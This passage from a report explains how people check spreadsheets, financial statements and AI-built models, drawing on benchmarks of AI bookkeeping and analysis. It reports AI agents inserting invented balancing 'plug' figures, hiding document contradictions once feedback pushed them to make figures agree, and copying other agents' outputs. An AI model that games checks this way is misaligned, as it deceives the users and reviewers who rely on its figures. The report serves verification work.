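Meeting to inspect a spreadsheet as a group may add little to pooling what each person finds alone. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) had students inspect a spreadsheet individually, then calculated what every possible group of three would have corrected by pooling its results. The average was 81%, close to Panko's 83% for groups that did meet. The study also reports that the gain in Panko's groups came only from combining what the individuals had already found. Two colleagues who inspect a workbook separately and then merge their lists should therefore get most of the benefit. It probably helps if they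 work differently, for example with one starting from the instructions and the other from the formulas.

### How analysts check an AI system's work

The spreadsheets in these experiments came without an explanation from an AI system, and having one changes how people inspect the work. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 people with data-analysis experience at a large software company review answers from ChatGPT's data-analysis tool. The participants could see the tool's explanation, its code and the data tables at each stage. The researchers recorded 52 reviews, 39 of which involved faulty answers.

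The analysts began 41 of the 52 reviews by following what the tool had done. They noticed a possible problem 31 times, and 17 of those times they looked at the data next. One task asked for the top-rated Nivea products. The tool had left out products under the brand name "Nivea Men", and one analyst found them by looking through the original table. The code ran without errors, so someone reading it could notice the omission only if they knew or suspected that the second brand name existed.

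Starting with the tool's explanation can mislead an analyst. In another task, the question was how many different products customers had returned, but the tool counted the units returned. One analyst worked out the expected answer from the tool's own explanation and code, found that it matched the result, and accepted it. Auditors can make the same mistake when they base an expectation on the figures they are testing.

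A quick check can fail in a similar way. One analyst said it would be reassuring if the percentages in a table of film genres and languages added up to 100%. The percentages in the faulty table did, but across the languages in each genre instead of across the genres in each language.

The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. The participants had also just seen a practice task with a deliberate error, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work. But its lesson for formula inspection seems right: the inspector should write down what a calculation should do before reading the AI system's account of it.

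### Reviewing an agent's steps as it works

The agent PISTA pauses to show its formulas so the user can inspect them one at a time. Sabouri and colleagues argue that this is better than reviewing a finished workbook, because by then many decisions have merged into one result. In their first study, with a simple prototype, five of the eight participants hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the change would affect later ones. When a user changes a step, PISTA therefore keeps the original version and rebuilds the later steps in a separate branch.

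The conventional agent in the later comparison was PISTA without its special features. The sixteen participants, twelve of them graduate students, each did one spreadsheet task with PISTA and one with the conventional agent. An expert had confirmed that each task could be done in 15 minutes.

| | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
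| Points covered when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Participants understood the agent's work better with PISTA, a statistically significant difference, but completed about the same share of the work with or without it. The gap in problems found is small for 16 people, the count includes problems that the tool flagged, and the total number of problems is unknown.

The evidence that participants caught errors a later review would have missed is thin, because it consists mainly of what they said they would have overlooked. A better test would plant known errors and give two groups equal time, one to watch the steps and the other to inspect the finished workbook with its formulas displayed. Greater trust could also reduce scrutiny. One participant said that PISTA made thorough checking feel less necessary.

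Sabouri and colleagues don't compare how long people spent reviewing. Review time matters more for large workbooks than for a 15-minute task. If an agent paused 150 times while building a financial model and each step took a minute to check, the user would spend two and a half hours checking and would have to be available throughout. Catching a misreading early could save some of that time, because everything built on it would otherwise need repair.

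Reviewing the agent's plan may provide part of PISTA's benefit with less effort. Before starting, PISTA's agent lists its planned actions and the choices the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values, and the user can edit the list. Five participants said this feature revealed discrepancies they would have missed. The strongest agents in MBABench-2.0 failed mostly because they misread instructions and used poor judgement, and such a list could expose these problems before the agent writes any formulas. The PISTA study didn't test the list separately, but reading it takes a few minutes. For a long model, it makes sense to approve the assumptions first, let the agent build without interruption, and then have someone who didn't approve them inspect each distinct formula.

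## Checking financial statements against each other

Financial statements often come as PDFs with no formulas to inspect. A checker can still test them against accounting identities using only simple arithmetic.

### The identities and the order of testing

The table applies each identity to the invented company from the start of the report, in thousands of dollars. The last column lists the most common extra items real companies need.

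| Test | Formula | Invented company | Possible extra items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotals | Sum of the lines = stated total | 85 + 65 + 220 = 370 | Small lines that the company doesn't show separately |
| Balance | Assets = liabilities + equity | 370 = 130 + 240 | Outside owners' stakes in subsidiaries |
| Retained earnings | Closing = opening + net income − dividends | 120 = 80 + 50 − 10 | Share buybacks, changes in accounting rules |
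| Cash | Closing = opening + cash flows from operations, investment and financing | 85 = 100 + 55 − 40 − 30 | Currency effects, cash that the company may not freely use |
| Opening balances | Opening balance = last year's closing balance | Cash: 100 = 100 | Restatements |
| Equipment | Closing = opening + purchases − depreciation | 220 = 200 + 40 − 20 | Sales, write-downs, currency effects |
| Debt | Closing = opening + new loans − repayments | 130 = 150 + 0 − 20 | Currency effects, unpaid interest added to a loan |

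The checker tests subtotals first because most of the other tests use them. If the report gives total assets as 380 instead of 370, the balance test fails too, and the checker could waste time looking for a missing liability. The balance, retained earnings and cash tests need only this year's statements. Testing the opening balances also requires last year's report, and testing the movements in equipment and debt often requires the notes to the accounts.

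Some figures should match across statements. For example, net income should be the same on the income statement and the cash flow statement, and the increase in receivables on the cash flow statement should equal the change in receivables on the balance sheet.

### Items that make correct statements look wrong

A checker who applies the short formulas to a real company will get false alarms. If the invented company had spent 5 buying back its shares and deducted this from retained earnings, the closing figure would be 115 instead of the 120 that the short formula gives. Other companies deduct buybacks on a separate line within equity, so the checker has to find out which method the company uses before adding buybacks to the formula.

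Exchange rates can change a cash balance without any payment. Suppose the company starts the year with euros worth 30 in dollars and holds them all year while the euro loses 10% against the dollar. Its cash in dollars falls by 3. The cash flow statement needs a separate line for this change, and without it the cash test shows a gap of 3.

Restatements affect the opening balances. If the company discovers an unrecorded bill of 5 from last year, it may correct last year's retained earnings from 80 to 75. This year's opening figure then differs from the one in last year's report, and a note should explain why. An unexplained difference is more worrying, because someone may have changed the old figures to make the new ones fit.

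Equipment sales are easy to get wrong. If a company sells a machine with a book value of 15 for 18, equipment on the balance sheet falls by 15, and the other 3 is a gain on the income statement. A checker who subtracts the sale price of 18 from equipment will report a false discrepancy of 3.

### How much rounding to allow

Companies usually round the figures in published statements to the nearest thousand or million, so even correct figures may not add up exactly. Suppose a company has 85.4 million in cash, 65.4 million in receivables and 220.4 million in equipment. A balance sheet in millions shows 85, 65 and 220, which add up to 370, but it shows the total as 371 because the unrounded sum is 371.2.

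Each rounded figure can be off by at most half a unit, so a test that uses *k* rounded figures can be off by at most *k* ÷ 2 units. The test of total assets uses four figures, so its limit is 2 units. In long statements this limit is too loose because many of the rounding errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of √(*k* ÷ 12) units. For 25 figures, the limit is 12.5 units but the standard deviation is only about 1.4, so any gap above 3 is worth investigating. A gap above 12.5 proves that rounding is not the only cause.

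A tolerance set as a percentage of total assets works badly because it can exceed a real error. If total assets are 370, a checker with a 1% tolerance would ignore gaps of up to 3.7, including a missing item of 3. If the statements are in a workbook, it is better to test the unrounded values and allow a difference of only 0.01 for the computer's tiny arithmetic inaccuracies. Rounding also hides small errors. One AI checker that Panda tested found all the planted errors in unrounded statements but only 79% of those in rounded ones.

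### What the size of a gap reveals

Suppose an AI agent prepares the invented company's statements but does not subtract the increase in receivables from cash flow. Cash from operations becomes 70 instead of 55, and closing cash becomes 100 instead of 85. The balance sheet takes its cash figure from the cash flow statement, so total assets come to 385, while debt and equity still come to 370.

The gap is exactly 15 because the identities are connected. Since assets equal debt plus equity, any change in cash must equal the changes in everything else:

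change in cash = change in debt + change in equity − change in receivables − change in equipment

−15 = −20 + 40 − 15 − 20

Without the 15 for receivables, the right-hand side adds up to 0. The gap equals the missing item, so the checker can look through the statements for a movement of that size.

The checker should also look for an entry equal to half the gap, which may have been added instead of subtracted. If the agent had done this with the 15, closing cash would be 115 instead of 85, a gap of 30. A gap divisible by 9 may come from two swapped digits, such as typing 58 instead of 85, a difference of 27.

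A matching number suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. This company's cash also fell by 15 during the year, so leaving the opening cash of 100 on the closing balance sheet would also give total assets of 385 and a gap of 15. The cash test can tell the two errors apart. With the missing receivables, the cash flow statement and balance sheet both show closing cash of 100, but if the old cash balance was left in place, the cash flow statement ends at 85 while the balance sheet shows 100.

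It is worth running all the tests even if the balance sheet balances, because two errors can offset each other. If the agent left out the receivables and also entered the equipment purchase in the cash flow statement as 55 instead of 40, closing cash would be 85 and the balance sheet would balance. The equipment test would still fail, since 200 + 55 − 20 is 235 and the balance sheet shows 220.

### Balancing figures

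Suppose the agent notices the gap of 15 and, instead of finding the missing item, calculates equity as total assets minus debt. Equity becomes 385 − 130 = 255, and the balance test passes because 385 = 130 + 255. It will now pass whatever happens, since the formula amounts to:

assets = debt + (assets − debt)

Accountants call a figure inserted to make a balance sheet balance a plug. In FrontierFinance, the agents often typed in an invented number as the plug. A plug written as a formula is harder to notice, because the cell looks calculated and the sheet still balances when the inputs change.

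Other tests can still find the error. Share capital is 120 and retained earnings are 80 + 50 − 10 = 120, so equity should be 240, which is 15 less than the balance sheet shows. To pass this test too, the agent would have to invent another line, such as "other equity" of 15. Vague lines like this are worth questioning, particularly if they have no opening balance and no note.

Some companies don't report total liabilities as a separate item in their machine-readable filings, so Panda calculated it as total assets minus total equity. This is a reasonable use of a balancing figure, but it means the balance test always passes for those companies and can't detect errors.

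Forecasts often contain a legitimate balancing figure too. If the company wants to hold at least 100 in cash and the forecast shows 85, the model may include 15 of new borrowing to cover the gap. But if a faulty formula makes costs 10 too high, the borrowing rises to 25 and no check fails. The reviewer should ask whether the new borrowing is believable.

In a workbook, the reviewer can find many balancing figures by checking whether the formula for equity or cash refers to the other side of the balance sheet. The reviewer can also introduce an error on purpose in a copy of the workbook, for example by typing 131 over the formula for closing debt and leaving the repayment of 20 on the cash flow statement unchanged. The balance check should then show a difference of 1. If it still shows zero, some other figure is offsetting the error.

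### A repair booked as equipment

Some errors don't violate any accounting identity, even in statements without a balancing figure. Suppose the company's costs of 300 include 30 for repairing a machine, but the bookkeeper records the repair as new equipment. Tax and depreciation stay the same.

| | Correct | Repair booked as equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | 300 | 270 |
| Net income | 50 | 80 |
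| Cash from operations | 55 | 85 |
| Equipment bought | 40 | 70 |
| Closing cash | 85 | 85 |
| Closing equipment | 220 | 250 |
| Total assets | 370 | 400 |
| Closing retained earnings | 120 | 150 |
| Total debt and equity | 370 | 400 |

Net income is 60% too high, yet every identity holds:

- balance: 400 = 130 + 270
- retained earnings: 150 = 80 + 80 − 10
- cash: 85 = 100 + 85 − 70 − 30
- equipment: 250 = 200 + 70 − 20

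The reason is double-entry bookkeeping. Bookkeepers record each transaction as a journal entry whose total debits equal its total credits. Paying for the repair should add a debit of 30 to costs and a credit of 30 to cash. The faulty entry debits equipment instead, but its debits and credits are still equal. The identities depend on that equality, so they hold even when the entry uses the wrong account.

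An invented transaction can also pass these checks. If the bookkeeper records a sale of 25 that never took place, debiting receivables and crediting revenue, net income rises to 75 and receivables to 90. Cash from operations stays at 55 because the larger increase in receivables cancels out the extra profit. Total assets still equal total debt plus equity, at 395.

Identities therefore test only whether figures agree, not whether an event happened or whether the company classified it correctly.

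The faulty statements do contain some clues for a sense check. Booking the repair as equipment reduces costs from 75% of revenue to 67.5%, and tax from about 29% of profit before tax to 20%. A checker who knows last year's percentages would probably ask why they fell. But a cheaper supplier or a tax credit could also lower them, so the drop doesn't prove an error.

### Evidence from outside the statements

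To prove that the 30 was a repair, the checker needs records that describe the purchase. The supplier's invoice is probably the best one. If it describes replacing a worn belt, the amount belongs in costs. If the work gave the machine a longer life or more capacity, accounting rules may allow the company to treat the amount as an asset. Someone has to judge which description fits.

The checker can also compare the statements with the asset register, a company's list of its equipment with dates and costs. The faulty statements show purchases of 70. If the register lists new equipment of only 40, the difference of 30 helps the checker find the repair. But if the bookkeeper also added the repair to the register, the totals will agree, and the checker has to look for a physical machine that matches the entry.

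A bank statement is weaker evidence of this error because it shows only that the company paid 30, which is true in both versions. At most, the name of a repair firm might raise suspicion. Bank records are much more useful for detecting the invented sale, since no customer will ever pay the 25. That takes time to become clear, because real customers may also pay after the end of the year.

As with tracing, the errors a check can find depend on where it starts. Looking up the invoice for each recorded equipment purchase finds repairs recorded as equipment, but not new machines recorded as repairs. To find those, the checker has to start from the repair account and look up the invoices for its entries.

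*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on bookkeeping tasks, includes an example of the opposite error. An invented law firm pays some costs for its clients and expects repayment, so it should record them as an asset. The AI system had to reconcile the firm's separate record of these costs with its main ledger and check whether the firm had classified them properly. Both records showed a balance of $0.00.

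Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reported that the two records agreed and that the ledger's amounts needed no correction. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense, so the amount was missing from both records. The model had found the bills but never opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees. Benchek and colleagues add that it treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing. A human checker could easily make the same mistake, since comparing two records doesn't reveal amounts missing from both.

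### How errors accumulate when AI systems keep the books

Many companies close their books at the end of each month by recording any missing transactions, comparing their accounts with bank statements and other records, and settling the final balances. In 2025, Penrose used a benchmark called AccountingBench to test how well AI systems could do this. The benchmark used a year of data from a real software company and compared the AI systems' results with a human accountant's.

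Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. All the models' errors built up over the following months, until overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. These models are now long out of date.

Errors can build up because each month's closing balance becomes the next month's opening balance, so an error that nobody corrects stays in the books. If each month overstated the balance by another 1%, it would be about 13% too high after a year. Checking each opening balance against the previous closing balance would not catch this, because both figures would contain the same error. This is a strong reason to compare AI-kept books with bank statements and other outside records every month, before any errors carry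 into the next close.

### Balance sheets that contradict their own entries

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on invoices, bank statements and other documents from invented companies. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the supporting documents and prepare a balance sheet. The best model, GPT-5, produced a completely correct balance sheet in 46% of cases.

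The researchers also used a conventional program to calculate a balance sheet from each model's own journal entries. For DeepSeek Chat, the calculated balance sheet was right in 47% of cases, but the one the model wrote was right in only 7%. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. These models often wrote entries that would have produced the right result, then added them up wrongly. It is therefore safer to let software calculate the statements from the entries than to let a language model write the totals.

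A correctly calculated balance sheet can still contain entries that lack proper support. For Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents, and a stronger instruction about citations hardly helped.

Tumpati and colleagues then gave the models feedback. When a model's balance sheet differed from the one its entries implied, the program listed the differences and let the model revise its answer once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points among the three models tested.

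But some cases contained documents that contradicted each other, such as two versions of the same bank balance. The models should have reported the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. With feedback, they did this less often. The share of contradictions identified correctly fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the drop for Gemini could be due to chance. This part of the test had only 23 contradictory cases, so even the largest drop amounts to about 12 cases.

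Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the list of differences pushed the models towards making the figures agree instead of questioning the documents. That explanation is plausible, and it implies that telling an AI agent to keep working until the balance sheet balances makes it more likely to hide a real problem. It would be better to ask the agent to leave a failed check visible and explain it.

None of the six models tested in FinBalance is current, so the scores probably understate what today's systems can do with clean documents. Real paperwork would be harder, because the documents in FinBalance are synthetic and much cleaner.

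### Right amounts in the wrong accounts

Other tests from 2026 measure errors that checking identities does not catch. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026) asked 12 models to reconstruct the journal entries that seven real organisations had made for 118 transactions in crypto-assets. They scored the amounts and the accounts separately, using each model's best of three attempts. On average, the models got 97.8% of the amounts right but chose the right main account in only 56.3% of the tasks.

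The choice was difficult because the typical task offered 569 accounts, and the same incoming payment could belong to different accounts depending on the trading strategy behind it. Whatever the organisation had recorded was counted as correct, and that may reflect its own habits more than any accounting rule, so some of the models' "wrong" choices may be defensible. Even so, the difference between the two scores is very large, and checking that the entries balance would not reduce it.

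In the main APEX-Accounting test, Benchek and colleagues gave nine models 160 month-end tasks at ten invented companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of them completely right every time.

The researchers also classified 74 failures by the three best models. Most were reasoning failures, and none came from misusing the software tools. In one, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular purpose, because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. The resulting entry could still balance, so the checker would have to read the report and notice who wrote it to find the error.

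Scores on this test are probably lower than they would be for everyday bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three earlier models had done badly. The tested models also couldn't ask questions, which an accountant would do.

The highest score on the undated leaderboard on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* is 71.5%, up from 56.4%, but the leaderboard uses 100 tasks instead of 160, so part of the increase may come from the change in tasks. Scores also vary between tests, as they do for the spreadsheet benchmarks. In DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had an accuracy of 79.2%.

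### When an error is large enough to matter

Once a checker has found an error, someone has to decide whether it is material. In US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Many companies and auditors have used a simpler rule that treats an error of less than 5% as immaterial.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates companies listed in the United States. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), SEC staff accept the 5% rule as a first step but reject relying solely on it or any other percentage. The bulletin is the staff's interpretation, not an SEC rule.

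The percentage size of an error isn't enough to judge whether it matters. The invented company's correct net income is 50, so reporting 52 is an error of only 4%. But suppose its bank can demand immediate repayment of the 130 of debt if net income falls below 51. Reporting 52 would then hide the fact that the company has broken the terms of its loan.

The SEC staff say that a small error may be material if it bears on whether the company has broken a loan agreement, turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend or a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, increases the managers' pay, or conceals an illegal transaction. It also matters how precisely the item can be measured. An error of 2 in a bank balance is harder to excuse than the same error in an estimate of how fast a machine wears out.

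The size of an error in percentage terms also depends on the figure the checker compares it with. The misclassified repair of 30 is 60% of the correct net income but only about 8% of total assets.

Errors that cancel out in the profit can still be material. If the company overstated both its revenue and its costs by 60, net income would still be 50, but revenue would be 15% too high, which would mislead anyone who judged the company by its sales. The SEC staff therefore want companies and auditors to assess each misstatement separately before considering them together. Small errors can also add up. Overstating profit by 2 a year makes retained earnings 10 too high after five years.

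A fixed materiality threshold is quick to apply, treats companies alike and leaves managers less room to argue that an inconvenient error doesn't matter. But it also lets dishonest managers know exactly how much they can misstate. In their guidance on materiality, SEC staff make this point about managers who adjust earnings by just less than the threshold, and warn that deliberate misstatements can be illegal even if they are immaterial. Experts saw no need to change the guidance at its 25th anniversary, according to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024).

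A percentage is a reasonable way to decide which errors to look at first, but not a reason to dismiss an unexplained gap, because a gap of 1 may come from errors of 61 and 60 that nearly cancel out. Once the cause is known, the size of the error often doesn't matter. The SEC staff consider it unlikely to be reasonable to leave a known error in a company's books if correcting it would take little money or time, and correcting one in a workbook usually takes a few minutes.

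## Testing a model with changed inputs and rebuilding it independently

Accounting identities test only one set of figures, so a forecasting model that balances with its current inputs can still give wrong results when someone changes them. Changing the inputs on purpose exposes many such faults, and the tester doesn't need to know the correct forecast. For example, raising the hotel's insurance cost by $10,000 should lower its forecast profit by exactly $10,000, even though nobody knows what next year's profit will be.

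### Zeros, extremes and simple cases

The tester works on a copy of the file and writes down the expected result before changing anything. The hotel's model forecasts a profit of $701,800, and four quick tests are:

| Change | Expected result | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of 0% | Loss of $1,240,000 (wages and insurance) | Revenue typed as a fixed number |
| Occupancy of 100% | Profit of $1,534,000 | Cleaning costs that don't rise with occupancy |
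| Insurance up by $10,000 | Profit of $691,800 | Insurance left out, or added instead of subtracted |
| Price up by 10% | Profit of $947,080 | A second copy of the price elsewhere in the model |

Changing one input at a time is best because it makes the cause of any unexpected result easy to find. In the hotel's monthly forecast, the August formula wrongly uses July's occupancy. If the tester raises August's occupancy from 84% to 90%, August revenue should rise to $267,840, but it stays at $238,080. A sense check would miss this error.

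Some inputs reduce a complicated formula to one a person can work out by hand. In the earlier valuation example, first-year cash of $8 million, growth of 2% and a discount rate of 10% gave a value of $100 million. With no growth, the value should be $8 million ÷ 0.10 = $80 million. With growth of 12%, the formula gives a meaningless −$400 million, because the formula works only when growth is below the discount rate. A good model would display a warning instead.

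Extreme inputs also activate formulas that normally do nothing. The invented company ends the year with cash of 85. If its costs rise by 100 and tax stays the same, cash falls to −15, and the model should either add borrowing or show a shortage. In MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues require workbooks to keep working after large but plausible changes, such as halving revenue, tripling the useful life of an asset or moving the valuation date by a year. Such changes can reveal divisions by zero, balance sheets that stop balancing and negative share counts. Many workbooks fail when the timeline changes. On the *DayMonthYear* task, 11 of 14 agents tied their models to the dates in the instructions.

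Changing one input at a time can miss errors that appear only when two change together. For example, a model may correctly handle lower revenue or later customer payments alone, but fail when both happen because cash runs out only in that case. A few combined scenarios are worth testing after the single changes.

### Metamorphic testing

In metamorphic testing, the tester runs a program at least twice and checks a relation that must hold between the results. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path through a network, which is hard to check when the network is large. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the path runs through C, the shortest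 distances from A to C and from C to B must also add up to the shortest distance from A to B.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes the idea as asking how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a systematic way. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a software-testing tool, gives a formal definition. For a program *P* and inputs *x* and *y*:

if *r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) holds, then *r*ₒ(*P*(*x*), *P*(*y*)) must hold

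Here *r*ᵢ is a relation between the inputs and *r*ₒ is a relation between the outputs. For the invented company, *y* could be the same inputs as *x* except that the company repays 5 more of its debt, with interest held fixed. Closing cash and closing debt must then each fall by 5, while profit stays at 50. The last column shows a faulty workbook in which someone typed 85 for closing cash.

| | Original | Repay 5 more | Repay 5 more, cash hardcoded |
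|---|---|---|---|
| Debt repaid | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Net income | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Closing cash | 85 | 80 | **85** |
| Closing debt | 130 | 125 | 125 |
| Total assets | 370 | 365 | **370** |
| Total debt and equity | 370 | 365 | 365 |

With the original inputs, the faulty workbook passes every identity because 85 happens to be right. After the inputs change, cash stays the same and the balance sheet is out by 5. Even if a balancing figure hid that gap, the tester would still see that cash had not fallen.

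If the model calculates interest on the average debt for the year, repaying 5 more reduces interest from 10 to about 9.82. Profit then rises to 50.18 and cash falls by only 4.82. This is correct behaviour, and a tester who expected cash to fall by exactly 5 would report a false alarm.

Other relations apply to almost any financial model. Doubling every amount of money in the inputs should double every amount in the results and leave the percentages unchanged, unless a formula contains a hidden fixed amount. Reordering a list of customers, or splitting one customer's sales into two rows, should not change the total.

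*Gimitest* points out that such relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, the hotel's faulty formula charged commission only on January's revenue. Doubling the rate doubles the year's commission, as it should, although the total is far too low. Adding $10,000 to February's revenue exposes the error, because commission at 15% should rise by $1,500 but doesn't change.

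Tests of this kind are unlikely to catch a misreading of the request. The agent that counted a full monthly salary twice a month produced a model with double the correct cost, but a 10% rise in salaries still increased that cost by 10%, as it should.

### Rebuilding the model independently

A second person or AI agent can check for misreadings by rebuilding the model from the original request and comparing the results. This resembles N-version programming, in which separate teams of software engineers write the same program. For a large model, rebuilding only the few calculations that matter most to the decision may be enough.

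The second builder should receive:

- the request in its original words
- the source documents
- any answers that the requester has given to questions
- a list of the results to report, such as revenue and closing cash for each month

The second builder shouldn't see the first workbook, its results or the first builder's explanation. Letting the first builder rewrite the request as a specification is also risky, because any misreading then becomes part of the instructions for both versions.

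AI agents need to be strictly separated from the original workbook, because a rebuild in the same folder may not be independent. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data. In trial runs without isolation, the agents found and copied other agents' outputs, so the researchers moved each agent into its own sealed environment.

Reading the five top-rated reports also made the agents less independent, and many switched methods without an analytical reason. On one question, 87% of the agents that had measured trading in dollars switched to the number of shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

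### Comparing the versions and settling differences

Comparing only the final answers can miss errors that cancel out. The hotel forecast with the wrong occupancy and the wrong price had exactly the right revenue, as a comparison with a rebuild would show:

| | First version | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Available room-nights | 29,200 | 29,200 |
| Occupied room-nights | **24,528** | 20,440 |
| Price per night | **$100** | $120 |
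| Revenue | $2,452,800 | $2,452,800 |
| Cleaning | **$613,200** | $511,000 |

The checker follows the calculation from the inputs towards the result and stops at the first line where the two versions differ. Here that line is the number of occupied room-nights, which also causes the difference in cleaning costs. After settling that line, the checker reruns both versions and continues, because there may be other differences further down, such as in the price.

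How to settle a difference between the two answers depends on its cause. If one builder made a formula error, that builder corrects it. If the builders used different source figures, the checker goes back to the source. If they read the request differently, the person who made the request has to decide. Averaging the answers doesn't settle the difference. If one builder valued a company on 31 December and the other valued it on 20 July, the average isn't its value on either date.

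Two careful builders can also get different results because the instructions leave something out. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to reproduce 72 numbers from a published study on immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents reproduced the estimates exactly. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the numbers to the last digit, although both agents usually got the direction and statistical significance right.

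The study did not explain four choices about preparing the data. One concerned the number 999,996, which the survey used to mark people who hadn't stated their income. Suppose 1% of people in a survey gave no answer and the rest had an average income of 40,000. Treating 999,996 as a real income would raise the average to about 49,600. A difference between two versions can therefore reveal a decision that nobody wrote down.

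The rebuild may also be right when the reference is wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues traced one persistent mismatch to an apparent misprint in the published study. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 language models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of those questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. However, the key was right for most of the questions the models got wrong.

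### Why two versions can agree on the wrong answer

In MBABench-2.0, seven agents reported a balance instead of a cash flow, and all seven gave the same wrong number, so comparing any two of their answers would not have revealed the error. Random slips seldom produce the same wrong number twice, so agreement between two builders is good evidence against a mistyped figure or a faulty cell reference. It is much weaker evidence against a misreading, because both builders read the same words and may well have learned the same habits.

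Suppose two builders are each wrong on 30 of 100 tasks. In the first column below, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same answer a third of the time. In the second, they tend to fail on the same tasks, and when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49 | 60 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 12 |
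| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 8 |
| Only one wrong | 42 | 20 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 3 ÷ 52 = 6% | 12 ÷ 72 = 17% |

The builders with shared errors disagree less often, so a user who doesn't know about the overlap will probably find their work more reassuring.

The proportions of 60% and a third come from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not be better at checking each other.

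*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, so the majority often outvoted a correct model.

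Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models share errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that much of the apparent shared ignorance in its data came from a preference for certain answer letters. This effect shouldn't carry over to financial models, which have no answer letters. But shared errors also appear when language models estimate numbers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that a few huge errors couldn't distort. (A correlation of 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 a perfect match.) Averaging 15 models therefore hardly reduced the errors they shared.

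None of these studies tested finished spreadsheets, and the last one used only small models, so the right overlap to assume for a financial model is unknown, though very unlikely to be zero.

Building the second version in a different form may help a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had AI models translate programming tasks into formal descriptions. Two wrong versions agreed less often when they used different formal languages (21.9% of the time instead of 25.2% on one set of tasks, and 5.7% instead of 10.1% on another). By analogy, rebuilding an Excel model in Python could be worthwhile. Using another company's AI model is also sensible, but a person who knows what the requester wanted is probably the best protection against both versions misreading the request in the same way.

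### Rerunning a statistical analysis

A statistical model estimates a relationship from data, such as the effect of an advertising campaign on hotel bookings. To check a model, the reviewer first runs the saved code on the raw data and confirms that it gives the reported numbers. Starting from a cleaned table would repeat any errors made in cleaning, such as treating the placeholder 999,996 as an income.

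Asking the AI system to redo the analysis is a different test because it produces a new analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that the same prompt with the same settings can produce different results. Redoing the analysis therefore helps show how much the answer depends on the analyst, but it can't confirm that the original numbers are reproducible.

The next step is to vary the choices that a competent analyst could have made differently. For the advertising campaign, the analyst could compare bookings with the previous month or with the same month last year, include or leave out a week with a large conference, and count bookings or room-nights. These three choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses, a small example of what statisticians call a multiverse analysis. If all eight show a rise, the conclusion doesn't depend on these choices. If only the four comparisons with the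 previous month show a rise, the season is a likely explanation.

The reviewer should decide which options are valid before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to reject those that undermine the conclusion. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one AI agent lists the options and another judges their validity before anyone runs them. Across ten published management papers, the second agent rejected 281 of 1,857 options. The system then ran 1,755 versions of the analyses, for $28 to $96 per paper.

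The published results usually kept their direction but often lost statistical significance. The share of versions that supported a result in both direction and significance ranged from none to 78%. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the versions that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used a different one. The ten papers weren't a random sample, and an unusual version counted as much as a standard one. A low share therefore shows that a result depends on particular choices, but not that it is false.

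### When AI analysts reach different conclusions

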